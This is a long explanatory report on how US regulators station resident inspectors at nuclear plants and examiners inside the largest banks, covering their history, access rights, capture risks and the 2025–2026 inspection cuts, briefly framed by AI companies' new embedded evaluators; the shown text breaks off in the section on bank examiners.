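# Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and on-site examiners at large banks, and embedded evaluators in AI companies

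## Why are some inspectors stationed permanently inside the firms they oversee?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, permanently stations employees called resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Each works at a single plant, and every operating plant has at least two. The NRC put the total at about 150 in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. Bank regulators assign on-site examiners to the largest American banks. Each examiner works full time on one bank and has a desk there or regular access to it. Most regulated industries have no equivalent, but in 2026 AI companies began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic's chief executive has compared the arrangement to bank supervision.

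### Three ways of overseeing a firm

A regulator can read what a firm sends in, visit it now and then, or keep a team there all year. Most regulators do some of each. The methods differ mainly in how much the regulator has to take on trust.

A small staff can cover thousands of firms by reading their reports, but the firms write those reports and know in advance which numbers the regulator will look at. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises nationally chartered banks, relied on this method in the 1980s, when computers had made remote monitoring practical and a 1981 hiring freeze had left it short of examiners. Its examiner staff shrank by a fifth while the number of troubled banks grew, and banks then failed in numbers not seen since the Great Depression. The OCC's *Evolution of Bank Supervision* concludes that remote monitoring can complement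 an on-site examination but cannot replace one. That seems right, although deregulation and a burst of speculative property lending hit the banks in the same years, and it is hard to know how many failures a larger staff would have prevented.

Examiners still visit most American banks periodically, every 12 months or, if the bank qualifies, every 18. A rule that Law360 reported in *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* may put nearly 200 more banks on the longer cycle. Inspectors used to visit nuclear plants periodically too, travelling from five regional offices. A typical operating reactor received about two inspections a month, each lasting two to five days.

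Visiting inspectors spent about a quarter of their working time on inspection at nuclear plants, according to the *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980). They spent a fifth of that time, or roughly one working hour in twenty, watching people work, and the rest reading documents. This left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relying heavily on the competence of the plant's owner and the accuracy of the owner's paperwork, as auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported in *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979). Surprise visits did not help much. NRC officials told the auditors that managers could usually predict the date of an inspection, and getting through the gate could take half an hour.

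Periodic inspections have two weaknesses. The firm knows far more about its own condition than any outsider does, and that condition changes between visits. A maintenance crew can leave a valve in the wrong position the day after the inspectors go, and a bank can pile up bad loans in the months between annual examinations. Continuous supervision, in which a standing team follows one firm all year, is meant to address both. The team learns what is normal at that firm, and because the team is always there, the firm can't tidy up before an inspection.

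Stationing inspectors permanently is also expensive. GAO estimated that covering a plant around the clock would take five or six inspectors, and advised against it so long as their job was only to observe and report. Even a daytime presence makes sense only where a failure would be very damaging and there are few firms to oversee. The United States has a few dozen nuclear sites and a handful of systemically important banks, meaning banks so large or connected that their failure could damage the whole financial system.

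### How the nuclear programme began

The idea of resident inspectors predates the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, with which people often associate it. From June 1974 to October 1976, the Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the NRC, ran a trial in which two inspectors moved close to the plants they inspected and covered four sites between them. The inspectors spent more time on site and came to know the plants better. The evaluation found no clear evidence that they had lost their objectivity, but the trial was too small and short to settle that question.

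The NRC then weighed five arrangements, which its chief staff official listed two decades later (Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*):

- inspectors travelling from regional offices, as before
- inspectors living near a cluster of sites, as in the trial
- at least one full-time inspector at each site
- inspectors on site 24 hours a day
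- inspectors in the control room 24 hours a day

The agency chose a full-time inspector at each site. It estimated that this would more than double the time inspectors spent at plants and cost only 30 percent more than the existing programme. The round-the-clock options would have cost much more and, in the agency's judgment, added little. GAO criticized the method, calling the study's criteria "very subjective". President Carter asked for resident inspectors in April 1977, and the Commissioners approved them that June.

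The NRC planned to have 22 residents in place by the end of September 1978 but had only eight, because relocating people at short notice proved difficult. (Later NRC histories give a figure of 20 for that year, which probably includes inspectors who had been assigned but had not yet arrived.) In March 1979, a stuck valve and misread instruments caused a reactor core at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, to partly melt. By late July the Commissioners had approved a minimum of two residents at most sites, and the staffing target for the end of fiscal 1980 rose from about 75 to 157.

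GAO thought this was too fast. The original plan had called for candidates with at least 18 months of NRC experience, and the auditors warned against sending underqualified people to reactors to meet a deadline. The NRC's own account partly supports this concern: most of the new junior residents were new hires with utility or Navy experience who would do much of their NRC training after they arrived. Money was also short, and in 1981 the agency settled for at least one resident per site, with more where the plant's design or record called for them. Every operating site had a resident by that year, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014).

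The residents used their time as the planners had hoped. In their first months, they spent about 95 percent of their working hours on site and a little over half of their working hours inspecting, about twice the share for visiting inspectors. These figures don't measure the effect on safety. Greher and colleagues reported that the companies licensed to operate the plants (licensees, in the NRC's vocabulary) told interviewers they liked having residents and found problems easier to discuss with someone nearby, but would not go so far as to say that residents made the plants safer.

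### How standing teams reached the largest banks

Bank examiners have been travelling since 1863, when Congress created the OCC. The early examiners could not follow any bank closely. By the OCC's account, one examiner in 1887 was responsible for 90 banks in seven states.

After the failures of the 1980s, the OCC concentrated its staff on the banks that posed the greatest threat to the system and placed examiners inside the 11 largest. The OCC dates this step to the end of that decade, while American Banker's *Examiners in residence should be pulled out of megabanks* dates it to the 1990s; the practice may have spread over several years. The reasoning resembled the NRC's. According to Banking Exchange's *Beneath the resident examiner shift*, regulators wanted examiners to see how a bank's processes ran from day to day. In fiscal 2005 dedicated on-site teams covered the 23 largest national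 banking companies, and by the time of the OCC's *2008 Annual Report* the midsize banks had resident teams too.

The teams were therefore already in place when the financial crisis of 2007–2008 began, but they did not prevent some of the banks they worked in, including Citigroup, from needing public money to survive.

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened oversight of the largest institutions. Much of the new work fell to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which oversees the holding companies that own the big banks. By 2014 it had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest. Critics had pointed out that examiners focused on one bank were poorly placed to see risks that ran between banks. The Fed also put more effort into examining the same issue at several banks at once, and into stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in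 a severe downturn.

Meanwhile, the OCC began moving examiners out of large banks. In December 2013 a review team led by Jonathan Fiechter, a former OCC official, and including regulators from Australia, Canada and Singapore, urged it to relocate resident examiners to shared offices. The reviewers worried that residents would miss problems common to several banks, or grow too close to the managers of their own. The OCC then announced that it would station fewer examiners inside large banks and rotate the rest, according to American Banker's *OCC plans to rotate resident examiners at large banks*. The large-bank programme still had about 620 examiners, according to Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision*. After the crisis, regulators watched the biggest banks more intensively, but the OCC did less of that work from inside the banks.

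The retreat went further on 28 September 2026, when the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, announced limits on how many days examiners may spend at the banks they oversee. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes the limits as part of a continuing push to narrow supervision.

### Who employs the inspectors, and who pays

Resident inspectors and bank examiners work for regulators, not for the firms they oversee. Resident inspectors are federal employees of the NRC, and OCC examiners are federal employees of a Treasury bureau whose head is appointed by the President, with the Senate's consent, for a five-year term. Since October 2025, the OCC has had a separate group for institutions with more than $500 billion in assets and those with a foreign parent (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Most Federal Reserve examiners work for the regional Reserve Banks through which the central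 bank operates, but the Fed is regrouping bank supervision into five regions with one leader each, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). In a large banking group, the OCC commonly supervises the national bank and the Fed supervises the parent company.

The firms pay for much of this oversight, but they pay the agency, and the agency pays the inspector. The NRC charges two main kinds of fee, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) distinguishes in a letter to the agency's chairman. Service fees cover work the NRC does on a specific licensee, including inspections. Annual fees spread most of the remaining cost across licensees. The law exempts some spending from fee recovery, and Congress still sets the NRC's budget each year.

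The OCC is more independent of Congress because it receives no annual appropriation and instead charges banks assessments based mainly on their size. According to the OCC, charging banks for their own supervision was meant to shield examiners from the politics of the federal budget. In the nineteenth century, banks paid the examiner directly, at $5 a day plus $2 for every 25 miles travelled. The Federal Reserve funds itself mainly from interest on the securities it holds, and the Dodd-Frank Act requires it to charge the largest holding companies for their supervision.

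### Being there is only part of it

These arrangements combine four things, any of which a regulator can have without the others, so having a desk inside the firm does not by itself explain why they work.

Physical presence is the most visible reason for stationing inspectors inside a firm. It matters a great deal at a nuclear plant, where the hazard lies in pumps, valves and the people operating them, and where an inspector can learn something by walking through a room. It matters less at a bank, where most of the evidence is in documents and databases that an examiner can read from anywhere. British regulators supervise their largest banks closely but tend not to station staff in them. Examiners may still need to be on site to review data that is too sensitive to leave the bank. In July 2026 the US bank regulators said they would limit the sending and storing of highly sensitive bank data,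 and *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) lists on-site review among the alternatives.

An inspector's rights to information come from law or, in a voluntary arrangement, from a contract. They cover which documents the inspector may demand, which meetings the inspector may attend and which employees must answer questions. Without these rights, an inspector stationed at the firm would see only what the firm chose to show. An inspector who has strong rights but works elsewhere could still learn a lot, given enough time and some idea of what to ask for.

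Continuous attention depends on how often information arrives and whether anyone is looking at it. The largest banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors spend most of their time reading them. The examiner of 1887 was inside each of his banks when he examined it, but he had 90 of them and could not pay continuous attention to any.

Expertise in one firm takes the longest to build. According to Callan, when GAO looked at the resident programme again in 1983, it noted that an inspector typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant fully. Knowing a plant's equipment and people is different from having technical depth. The NRC never expected a resident to master every discipline, and it sends specialists from its regional offices in fields such as welding and radiation protection. A regulator builds expertise in a firm by keeping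 the same people assigned to it, whether or not they work on site.

The resident inspector has all four. Since 2014, bank examiners have increasingly had some without the others, as they moved out of the building but stayed assigned to the same bank. The OCC's new limits on examiner days could continue this pattern if examiners keep following the same banks from their own offices. But the stated aim is narrower supervision, so the limits seem at least as likely to reduce the attention banks receive as to change where examiners work.

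Keeping the same people at the same firm also creates the main risk of stationing inspectors on site, which is regulatory capture. A captured regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees over those of the public. Capture can come from material rewards, such as the prospect of a job at the firm, or from shared outlook, social ties and deference (cultural capture). Before the nuclear programme had properly started, a committee of the House of Representatives warned that an inspector who saw more of the plant's staff than of NRC colleagues would naturally become less objective. The NRC did not dispute this. It had found that a single full-time inspector at each site carried the greatest risk to objectivity of any option it considered, but it judged that careful selection, regular contact with regional supervisors and limited tours of duty would keep the risk manageable.

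## What does a resident inspector at a nuclear plant do, and what may the inspector see?

Resident inspectors do two kinds of work, which the NRC counts separately. They monitor the plant's condition, which the agency calls "plant status", and they carry out formal inspections by written procedure. Before the latest cuts, each plant received about 33 such procedures a year, according to the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025). Formal inspections end in a published report, but plant status work leaves no public record unless it turns up something worth inspecting.

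### A working day

The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, lists what residents should know about and leaves the order of their checks, and much of the frequency, to their judgment. A day that followed the list would begin in the control room.

In the control room, the inspector checks the panels for equipment in an unexpected position, alarms that have stayed lit and readings that are drifting, and talks to the operators if they are free. Several times a week the inspector also reads the logs, including the operators' shift log, the list of equipment out of service, the chemistry records and the standing orders for the crew. The licensee keeps these logs, and an inspector who has just seen the panels can check the logs against them. Water escaping from the reactor's cooling system may mean that a pipe or seal is failing, so residents follow the leak rate closely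 and look harder once unexplained leakage passes a tenth of a gallon a minute.

Resident inspectors attend shift turnovers, where the outgoing crew briefs the incoming one, and planning meetings, where managers go through the day's work. They attend mainly to find out which jobs carry the most risk, so they can watch them. For example, an inspector will want to know beforehand if a crew plans to take a backup pump apart while another pump is already out of service.

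Next, residents screen every new entry in the database where the licensee's staff record the problems they notice. They either read the entry or sit in on the meeting where managers review it. They look for repeated failures and for damage that staff have come to tolerate. They also compare the entries with what they have seen in the plant. If an inspector sees a leak on Monday and nobody has entered it by Wednesday, the licensee may be overlooking problems or setting too high a threshold for reporting them.

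Residents then walk through the plant, favouring equipment that matters most to safety and rooms they have not visited lately. They look for corrosion, loose anchor bolts, standing water, scaffolding that could fall on a safety system, unlocked doors to high-radiation areas, signs of tampering, and workers who seem too tired to do their jobs. Sometimes they join a plant operator on rounds, which can reveal improvised fixes that nobody has written down.

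The NRC's rule of thumb is that once a single question is likely to take more than about half an hour, the resident should switch from this looking around to the relevant inspection procedure. Many of those procedures consist of watching people work. A resident may observe a test of an emergency generator, or check how the licensee weighed the risk before taking equipment out of service for repair. The procedure for checking these risk assessments calls for 12 to 22 cases. Inspectors choose cases for their importance, not at random, and the NRC acknowledges in its *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) that the cases cover only a small part of what goes on at a plant.

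Residents do some inspections at night or on weekends. According to the NRC, they also make the agency's first assessment of any accident or equipment failure and take safety complaints from plant workers. They report to a branch chief in the regional office, and managers there must keep in touch with them through routine calls, emails and visits. Residents give the branch chief periodic updates on matters such as a rising leak rate.

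The NRC expects plant status work to take 754 hours a year at a site with one reactor, 804 at a site with two and 1,114 at a site with three. At a two-reactor site, that is a little over three hours per working day, shared between the residents.

### Training and share of the inspection work

Some residents come from the Navy's nuclear programme, some from the industry and some straight from college. Under the NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025), they qualify mostly by showing a mentor that they can do each task. They must take only four courses: a full series on the type of reactor they will inspect, and shorter ones on site access, root-cause investigation and the mathematics of accident risk.

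A branch chief watches the candidate do routine inspection work and decides whether the candidate is ready for a site. Candidates who pass can move to a plant while they are still apprentices, so a new inspector in the resident office may not have finished training. To qualify fully, candidates work through simulated cases before a board of at least three assessors. The candidate's own supervisor cannot chair the board. The board has two or three hours with each candidate, and a senior regional manager makes the final decision.

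Residents carry out only part of the baseline inspection, the minimum that every American power reactor receives. Specialists from the regional offices handle much of the work on engineering, radiation protection, emergency planning and security. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the NRC's top staff official, puts the baseline before the recent cuts at 2,018 hours a year for a typical two-reactor site. King divides the hours by subject and not by inspector, so the residents' share can only be estimated. They do most of the inspection in two areas, reactor safety apart from engineering and the follow-up of problems and events, which together came to just under 1,200 hours. Regional staff did some of that work and residents did a little security work, so the residents' share was probably about half of the baseline.

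Two full-time residents together work roughly 4,000 hours a year. Plant status and direct inspection would account for less than half of that. The NRC does not count preparing for an inspection or writing it up as inspection time, and residents also need hours for training, leave and responding to problems at the plant.

### What the inspector may see

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires a licensee to give the NRC's resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". It gives the same access to other inspectors whom the NRC's regional office names as likely to visit. Both groups must identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety, but they do not need an appointment.

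The NRC explained at the time that it added the comparison with plant employees at the request of people who had commented on the draft rule. The comparison stops a licensee from treating inspectors as visitors, but it also means that inspectors cannot claim exemption from requirements that apply to staff. According to legal guidance from the NRC, if new employees need a reasonable period of training, or an escort until they know the site, the licensee may ask the same of an inspector.

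A separate clause bars the licensee's employees and contractors from telling others at the site that an inspector has arrived or is present, unless the inspector asks them to. Together, this clause and the access right address the advance warnings and gate delays that used to make surprise visits less effective. Workers can still notice when an inspector enters the room.

The licensee must also provide office space, which the NRC has to approve. The agency supplies the furniture, equipment and telephones.

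Resident inspectors can see logs and fault reports and sit in on the committees that review plant operations and safety. The NRC also encourages them to attend the panels, usually held quarterly, where managers discuss the plant's safety culture and whether workers feel free to raise concerns. Inspectors who attend learn what worries managers as well as what the licensee has reported.

Resident inspectors cannot enter every part of a plant, mostly for their own protection. Some rooms are too radioactive to enter while the reactor is running, and some underground vaults stay closed for long periods. Residents are supposed to find out when such places will open and plan a visit, but the NRC does not expect licensees to open every closed area for an inspection. Where residents still cannot go in, they may rely on photographs and video from the licensee, which chooses what to film.

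### What a resident cannot do alone

A resident who finds a serious problem tells the plant's operators and NRC managers. The licensee has to correct it, and the NRC decides whether to take enforcement action. During an emergency, residents watch from the control room but must not interfere with the crew. Regional managers decide when normal inspections resume.

A resident inspector cannot invent requirements. The licensee's obligations come from the plant's licence and the regulations, not from the inspection manual, which sets out what inspectors should examine. An inspector who demanded that a plant meet the manual would be misusing it, and might in effect be imposing a new requirement on an already licensed plant. The NRC allows such a change, called a "backfit", only after a separate review.

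The region also controls how far residents may depart from the inspection plan. Residents need approval from regional managers to examine fewer cases than a procedure's minimum, and should get the branch chief's approval to exceed its maximum. They can ask regional specialists for help, for example when they suspect that corrosion has weakened a pipe, but they don't control those specialists' schedules. Residents have wide freedom to look and ask questions, but much less say in how the agency responds to what they find.

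### How an observation becomes a finding

Since April 2000 the NRC has graded what its inspectors find under the Reactor Oversight Process. The previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent and subjective. The new one divides safety into seven areas, called cornerstones, including preventing events that disrupt the reactor, keeping emergency equipment ready, and protecting workers and the public from radiation. In each area the NRC combines inspection findings with performance indicators that licensees report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

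Each finding gets a colour for its safety significance, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red (high). A white, yellow or red finding generally leads to an additional inspection to establish the cause and check the repair, but a green one does not. The inspector tells the licensee about minor problems, which rank below green, and normally leaves them out of the report.

Suppose a resident touring a pump room sees that the bolts holding an emergency cooling pump to the floor are loose. The resident tells the licensee and checks whether the problem is already in the fault database. The licensee's engineers then judge whether the pump could still work in an accident, and the resident reviews that judgment, with help from the region if the question is technical. If the bolts loosened because the licensee neglected their maintenance, the resident has a possible finding.

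The grade then depends heavily on whether the pump would have worked. Under the criteria that the Commission approved in March 2026, a problem with emergency equipment generally counts as more than minor only if it has actually affected the equipment's performance. If the loose bolts had only reduced the pump's safety margin, the problem would be minor and would not appear as a finding, but if the pump would have failed, the finding would be at least green. Further screening questions then determine whether the case needs a detailed risk evaluation, which could raise it to white or higher. The licensee must correct any breach of the rules, whatever its grade.

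An inspection at the Palisades plant in Michigan shows what happens once the NRC has settled on a colour. Three radiation protection specialists carried it out rather than the plant's residents, but the agency grades residents' findings under the same system and publishes them in quarterly reports. The inspection ran from 23 February to 20 March 2026. The team discussed the results with the licensee on 12 August, and the NRC issued the report on 31 August. In the accompanying letter, *Palisades Nuclear Plant*, Ziolkowski (2026) informed the company of two green findings, both of which involved violations of NRC requirements.

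The NRC treated the violations as "non-cited", its usual way of recording a breach of low significance without escalating enforcement. The company had 30 days to contest the violations or their grading in writing, with its reasons. Any reply would go to NRC headquarters, with copies to the regional office and the resident inspector at Palisades, and both the letter and the reply would be open to the public. Because the findings were green, they did not by themselves call for an additional inspection. A branch chief approved the report, which was published more than five months after the inspection ended. The public may have to wait for the agency to finish grading a problem that the licensee can learn about on the day the inspector sees it.

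### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Congress told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to make its inspections more efficient. On 23 May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process, reduce unnecessary burdens and concentrate on credible risks. Each inspection procedure sets a range for the number of cases to examine. In the first change, on 1 July 2025, inspectors began aiming for the minimum of that range instead of the middle, their normal target.

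In February 2026 King proposed much larger cuts. Together with the earlier change, they would reduce the baseline by 38 percent.

| Area of inspection | Hours a year before | Hours a year under King's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety, including engineering | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance indicators, problem resolution and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
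| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The Commission approved the plan on 25 March with several changes, set out in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). King had wanted to abolish the team inspection that examines how well a licensee finds and fixes its own problems. The Commission kept it but made it smaller, narrower and less frequent. It also cut engineering inspections more than King had asked. He had proposed replacing a programme that averaged 280 hours a year with one 175-hour inspection a year. The Commission ordered the 175-hour inspection every three years, which the NRC calculates as about 58 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the old average.

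The NRC still describes the overall cut as 38 percent, but that figure was for King's version. The Commission's changes subtract about 117 hours a year for engineering and restore some hours for the team inspection. The NRC says it will use the hours saved on engineering for higher-priority oversight, so the final total is hard to determine.

The NRC has long tested plants' defences with mock attacks. By 2028 it will stop leading these drills and instead observe licensees running them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

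### More work for the residents

King's plan keeps at least two residents at every operating site to preserve daily observation and quick response to events. That commitment applies only to today's large reactors. The NRC has not yet decided whether the smaller and newer designs under development need residents.

The residents' inspections shrink by 232 hours a year, less than a third of the total cut. Most of the rest of the cut comes from work that regional specialists used to do, and residents are to take over part of the specialist work that remains. King expected residents to spend 40 to 80 hours a year helping with engineering inspections and another 60 on emergency planning, security, the retraining of reactor operators and the storage of spent fuel. They would spend the remaining time filling in wherever the region was short of people. The engineering hours will presumably be lower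 than King expected, now that the inspection happens every three years.

Residents will therefore probably carry out a larger share of a smaller programme, including some work outside their usual expertise. The Commission ordered new training for them in the areas they are taking over, which should help but is unlikely to give them the specialists' technical depth.

Some formal inspections are also becoming part of the daily routine. Residents no longer have to make a separate quarterly inspection of control room operators, because they see them at work anyway. They now check most of the reactor safety indicators as part of plant status. This saves time and may lose little, but plant status work does not have to appear in inspection reports, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether anyone made these checks and how thoroughly.

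### The agency's case

King's argument rests on 25 years of improving results. The yearly number of events that brought a reactor measurably closer to an accident fell by about 60 percent. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at roughly half the rate of the programme's first five years. The average yearly number of findings above green has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before. The baseline hours had fallen only 7 percent. The NRC (2026) quoted its chairman, Ho Nieh, in its announcement of the decision as saying that the changes "right-size" the oversight programme.

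There is also a reasonable case that some inspections found very little. Over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings under the procedure for checking how licensees resolve problems, more than under any other. Twelve were white, and residents and regional inspectors found all twelve during other work, not during the large team inspection. The regions had long applied the threshold between minor and green findings differently. After training in 2015, their numbers moved closer together and the national count of green findings fell, so the count evidently depended on how inspectors read the threshold as well as on the condition of the plants.

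The industry has wanted fewer inspections for years. In 2018 its trade group asked for a 20 percent cut in baseline inspection hours, and 25 percent or more for the best-performing plants, according to Power Magazine's 2019 article *NRC Staff Recommends Scaling Back Reactor Inspections*. The 2026 cut is nearly twice the 20 percent the group requested.

### The objections

Safety improved while plants were receiving about 2,000 hours of baseline inspection a year, so we can infer much less about how plants will do with 1,245 hours than with 2,000. If inspectors helped cause the improvement, by catching problems early or by keeping licensees careful, cutting their hours could undo some of it. King concedes that the trends cannot show exactly how many hours of inspection are enough. He also notes that part of the fall in serious findings came from a change in how the NRC grades security problems,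 and that unplanned shutdowns had risen slightly in the most recent years of data.

He acknowledges that without large teams to examine a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss hidden faults and take longer to notice early signs of decline. He wrote this before the Commission cut the engineering inspection further. The risk of missing hidden faults seems the most serious of the objections, because a design error can go unnoticed for years in equipment that looks sound on a walk through the plant, the kind of inspection residents do best.

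The head of the NRC's Region III office, which oversees Palisades, formally dissented from the new threshold for green findings, and the agency has kept the text of the dissent private. King expects fewer published findings and acknowledges that outsiders may lose confidence in the programme. In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC points out that licensees must still correct every breach. That addresses the worry about repairs, but many small maintenance lapses that might once have appeared as a run of green findings could now go into the licensee's database and never reach a public report.

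The NRC is making these changes with a smaller staff. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published on 28 September 2026, found that the agency had lost a net 500 or so employees between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress had given it new powers to hire quickly and pay more, but by July 2026 the NRC had used only one of them, to award $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people. It had also repeatedly delayed a planning tool meant to identify the staff it needs most. The total covers the whole agency, so the number of inspectors who left cannot be worked out from it. But the losses make it less certain that the regions could send extra specialists if residents began to find more trouble, or rebuild the old programme if the new one failed.

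Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior minority members of the subcommittees that handle the NRC's budget, doubted in a letter of 18 September 2026 that the agency had adequately considered how so many simultaneous changes would affect safety. They support efficient regulation, and much of the letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee released, concerns a separate proposal to loosen radiation rules. They asked for every internal dissent, a list of inspections that the NRC had postponed or narrowed to make room for the reforms, and the level of performance that would lead it to restore a requirement.

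The Commission has answered that last request only in general terms. It told the staff that they could adjust the programme again if they saw "a significant decline in safety performance", but it did not define such a decline. The staff aim to finish their first review of the new system in December 2028. They will have fewer inspection hours and fewer published findings from which to judge whether safety has declined.

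## What do examiners at the largest banks do, and what may they see?

A systemically important bank may have dozens of examiners from two agencies, compared with two or three resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. Many of the specialists are part of the standing team. The examiners can see almost anything the bank writes down. Most of their work is judging whether managers understand the risks the bank is taking and keep them within limits.

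### Two agencies, two teams

An examiner-in-charge leads the OCC's team at each large bank and works on that bank full time. According to his official OCC biography, Mark Richardson joined the agency in 2009 as an examiner on the governance team at Citibank. He led the Citibank team from January 2014 and the JPMorgan Chase team from June 2015 until April 2019, when he became one of three deputy comptrollers overseeing the large banks.

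About 65 OCC examiners worked on site at JPMorgan in 2012, according to testimony the Comptroller gave to a House committee that year (Curry, 2012, *Testimony of Thomas J. Curry*). Team sizes for named banks are rarely published. The JPMorgan team covered commercial and consumer lending, mortgages, trading, technology, internal audit and compliance with laws such as those against money laundering. Curry said examiners on such teams generally had 20 or more years of experience. They could also call on lawyers, economists and other experts elsewhere in the agency.

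The Federal Reserve's team oversees the parent company. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the fullest public account of these teams. It describes the work of the economists' colleagues but does not assess whether that work succeeds. In early 2016 the New York Fed oversaw 12 of the 16 firms that the Federal Reserve considered most important to the financial system. In 2014 each of its firms in this group had a core team of 8 to 21 people (12 on average), plus 2 to 18 specialists in particular risks (9 on average). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has quoted a press report of 15 to 40 people per large bank, roughly double the number before the crisis. The two sets of figures are consistent if the reporters counted the specialists.

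A senior supervisory officer heads each New York Fed team and deals with the firm's chief executive and board. Financial analysts follow earnings, capital and liquidity (the firm's ability to pay what it owes on time). Other team members study how each major business makes money, or how the firm governs itself and pays its staff. Risk specialists cover risks such as bad loans, market losses, operational failures and faulty models. They report to both the head of the team and the head of their own risk department.

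Before 2011, the specialists moved from firm to firm as projects came up. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed decided that examiners had focused too narrowly on controls and needed to understand the underlying businesses, so it began assigning specialists to individual firms for long periods. The share who spent at least two-thirds of their time on one firm rose from under 5 percent to over 30 percent.

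The OCC and the Fed divide their work according to the bank's legal structure. In 2012 JPMorgan's main national bank, which the OCC supervised, held about $1.8 trillion of the group's $2.3 trillion in assets. By law the Fed relies as far as possible on the OCC's examinations of the national bank. Large banks usually run their businesses without much regard to these legal boundaries, so one business may fall under both teams. The agencies exchange plans and findings, and sometimes examine a subject together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces many consumer laws at large banks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees their brokerage arms.

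The European Central Bank (ECB) has used a different design since it took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014. Each bank has one joint supervisory team, made up of ECB staff and supervisors from the countries where the bank operates. The team is led by an ECB coordinator, who normally comes from a country other than the bank's home country. The team monitors the bank all year from the supervisors' offices. When the ECB wants a long inspection on the bank's premises, it appoints a separate inspection team with its own leader.

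### The yearly cycle

The OCC's examiner-in-charge draws up a strategy for the year, which lists the planned examinations and the working days and expertise each will need. A deputy comptroller approves it. *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), the OCC's handbook for this work, tells examiners to discuss the strategy with the bank's managers. The New York Fed does not show its plan to the firm. A bank that knows the plan can have the right people and documents ready, but it can also work out which areas examiners are unlikely to examine.

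Examiners spend most of the year on what the Fed calls continuous monitoring. They meet managers at every senior level, and risk specialists also meet the bank's internal auditors. Some meetings have a fixed agenda, while in others managers raise whatever they think is important. Examiners ask how managers reached a decision and what analysis they did beforehand. They often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. Comparing managers' answers is perhaps the closest a bank examiner comes to checking the operators' log against the control panel, as a nuclear resident can.

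Between meetings, examiners read the bank's reports and data. Eisenbach and colleagues explain that Fed teams may ask for any report or data the firm produces and have access to its internal reporting systems. They are most interested in papers written for directors and senior managers, because these show what the people making a decision knew at the time. Examiners receive so much material that they read the regular reports mainly for changes since the last one.

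OCC examiners update their assessment every quarter, generally within 55 days of the quarter's end. They rate the amount of each kind of risk and, separately, how well the bank manages it. The OCC therefore doesn't necessarily count large trading losses against a bank if managers understood the risk and the bank had enough capital to absorb the losses.

A targeted examination goes deeper into one product, function or risk. At the New York Fed, the team writes to the bank to announce the examination and request documents, and lists the questions it wants to answer in an internal memo. Examiners then interview staff, analyse data and may test a sample of transactions. They present the results at a closing meeting, then send a written report. Other Fed officials review the work at each stage. Because this takes a long time, teams often prefer a less formal enquiry, which can lead to the same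 demands on the bank.

In 2014, New York Fed staff working on the largest firms spent about 13 percent of their time on examinations of single firms and 11 percent on these less formal enquiries. They spent another 16 percent on reviews of several firms at once, and the remaining 60 percent on routine monitoring and other duties, some unrelated to supervision.

Examiners can compare several banks to see whether one is managing a risk less carefully than its peers. The biggest comparison in 2016 was the Fed's annual review of capital planning, which covered 33 firms. If the Fed objected to a firm's plan, it could restrict the firm's dividends and share buybacks. The Fed ran similar reviews of liquidity and of preparations for an orderly failure.

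The year's work contributes to a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The OCC rates a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market movements, then gives an overall rating. The Fed rates the parent company separately. In the system Eisenbach and colleagues describe, the team proposed the rating and a committee from across the Federal Reserve made the final decision, usually considering all the largest firms together to keep the ratings consistent. A poor rating can prevent a firm from buying another bank or opening branches.

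At least once in each cycle, the OCC sends the board a report of examination with the ratings, the main weaknesses and the corrections managers have promised. The examiner-in-charge then meets the directors. Managers have usually heard the findings already, but the OCC can go to the board first if it thinks a subject is better discussed without managers.

### Judging managers, mostly in secret

Under federal law, examiners at national banks may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. But large banks carry out millions of transactions a day, as Curry told the House committee, so examiners do not check each one and concentrate instead on the bank's risk managers and governance.

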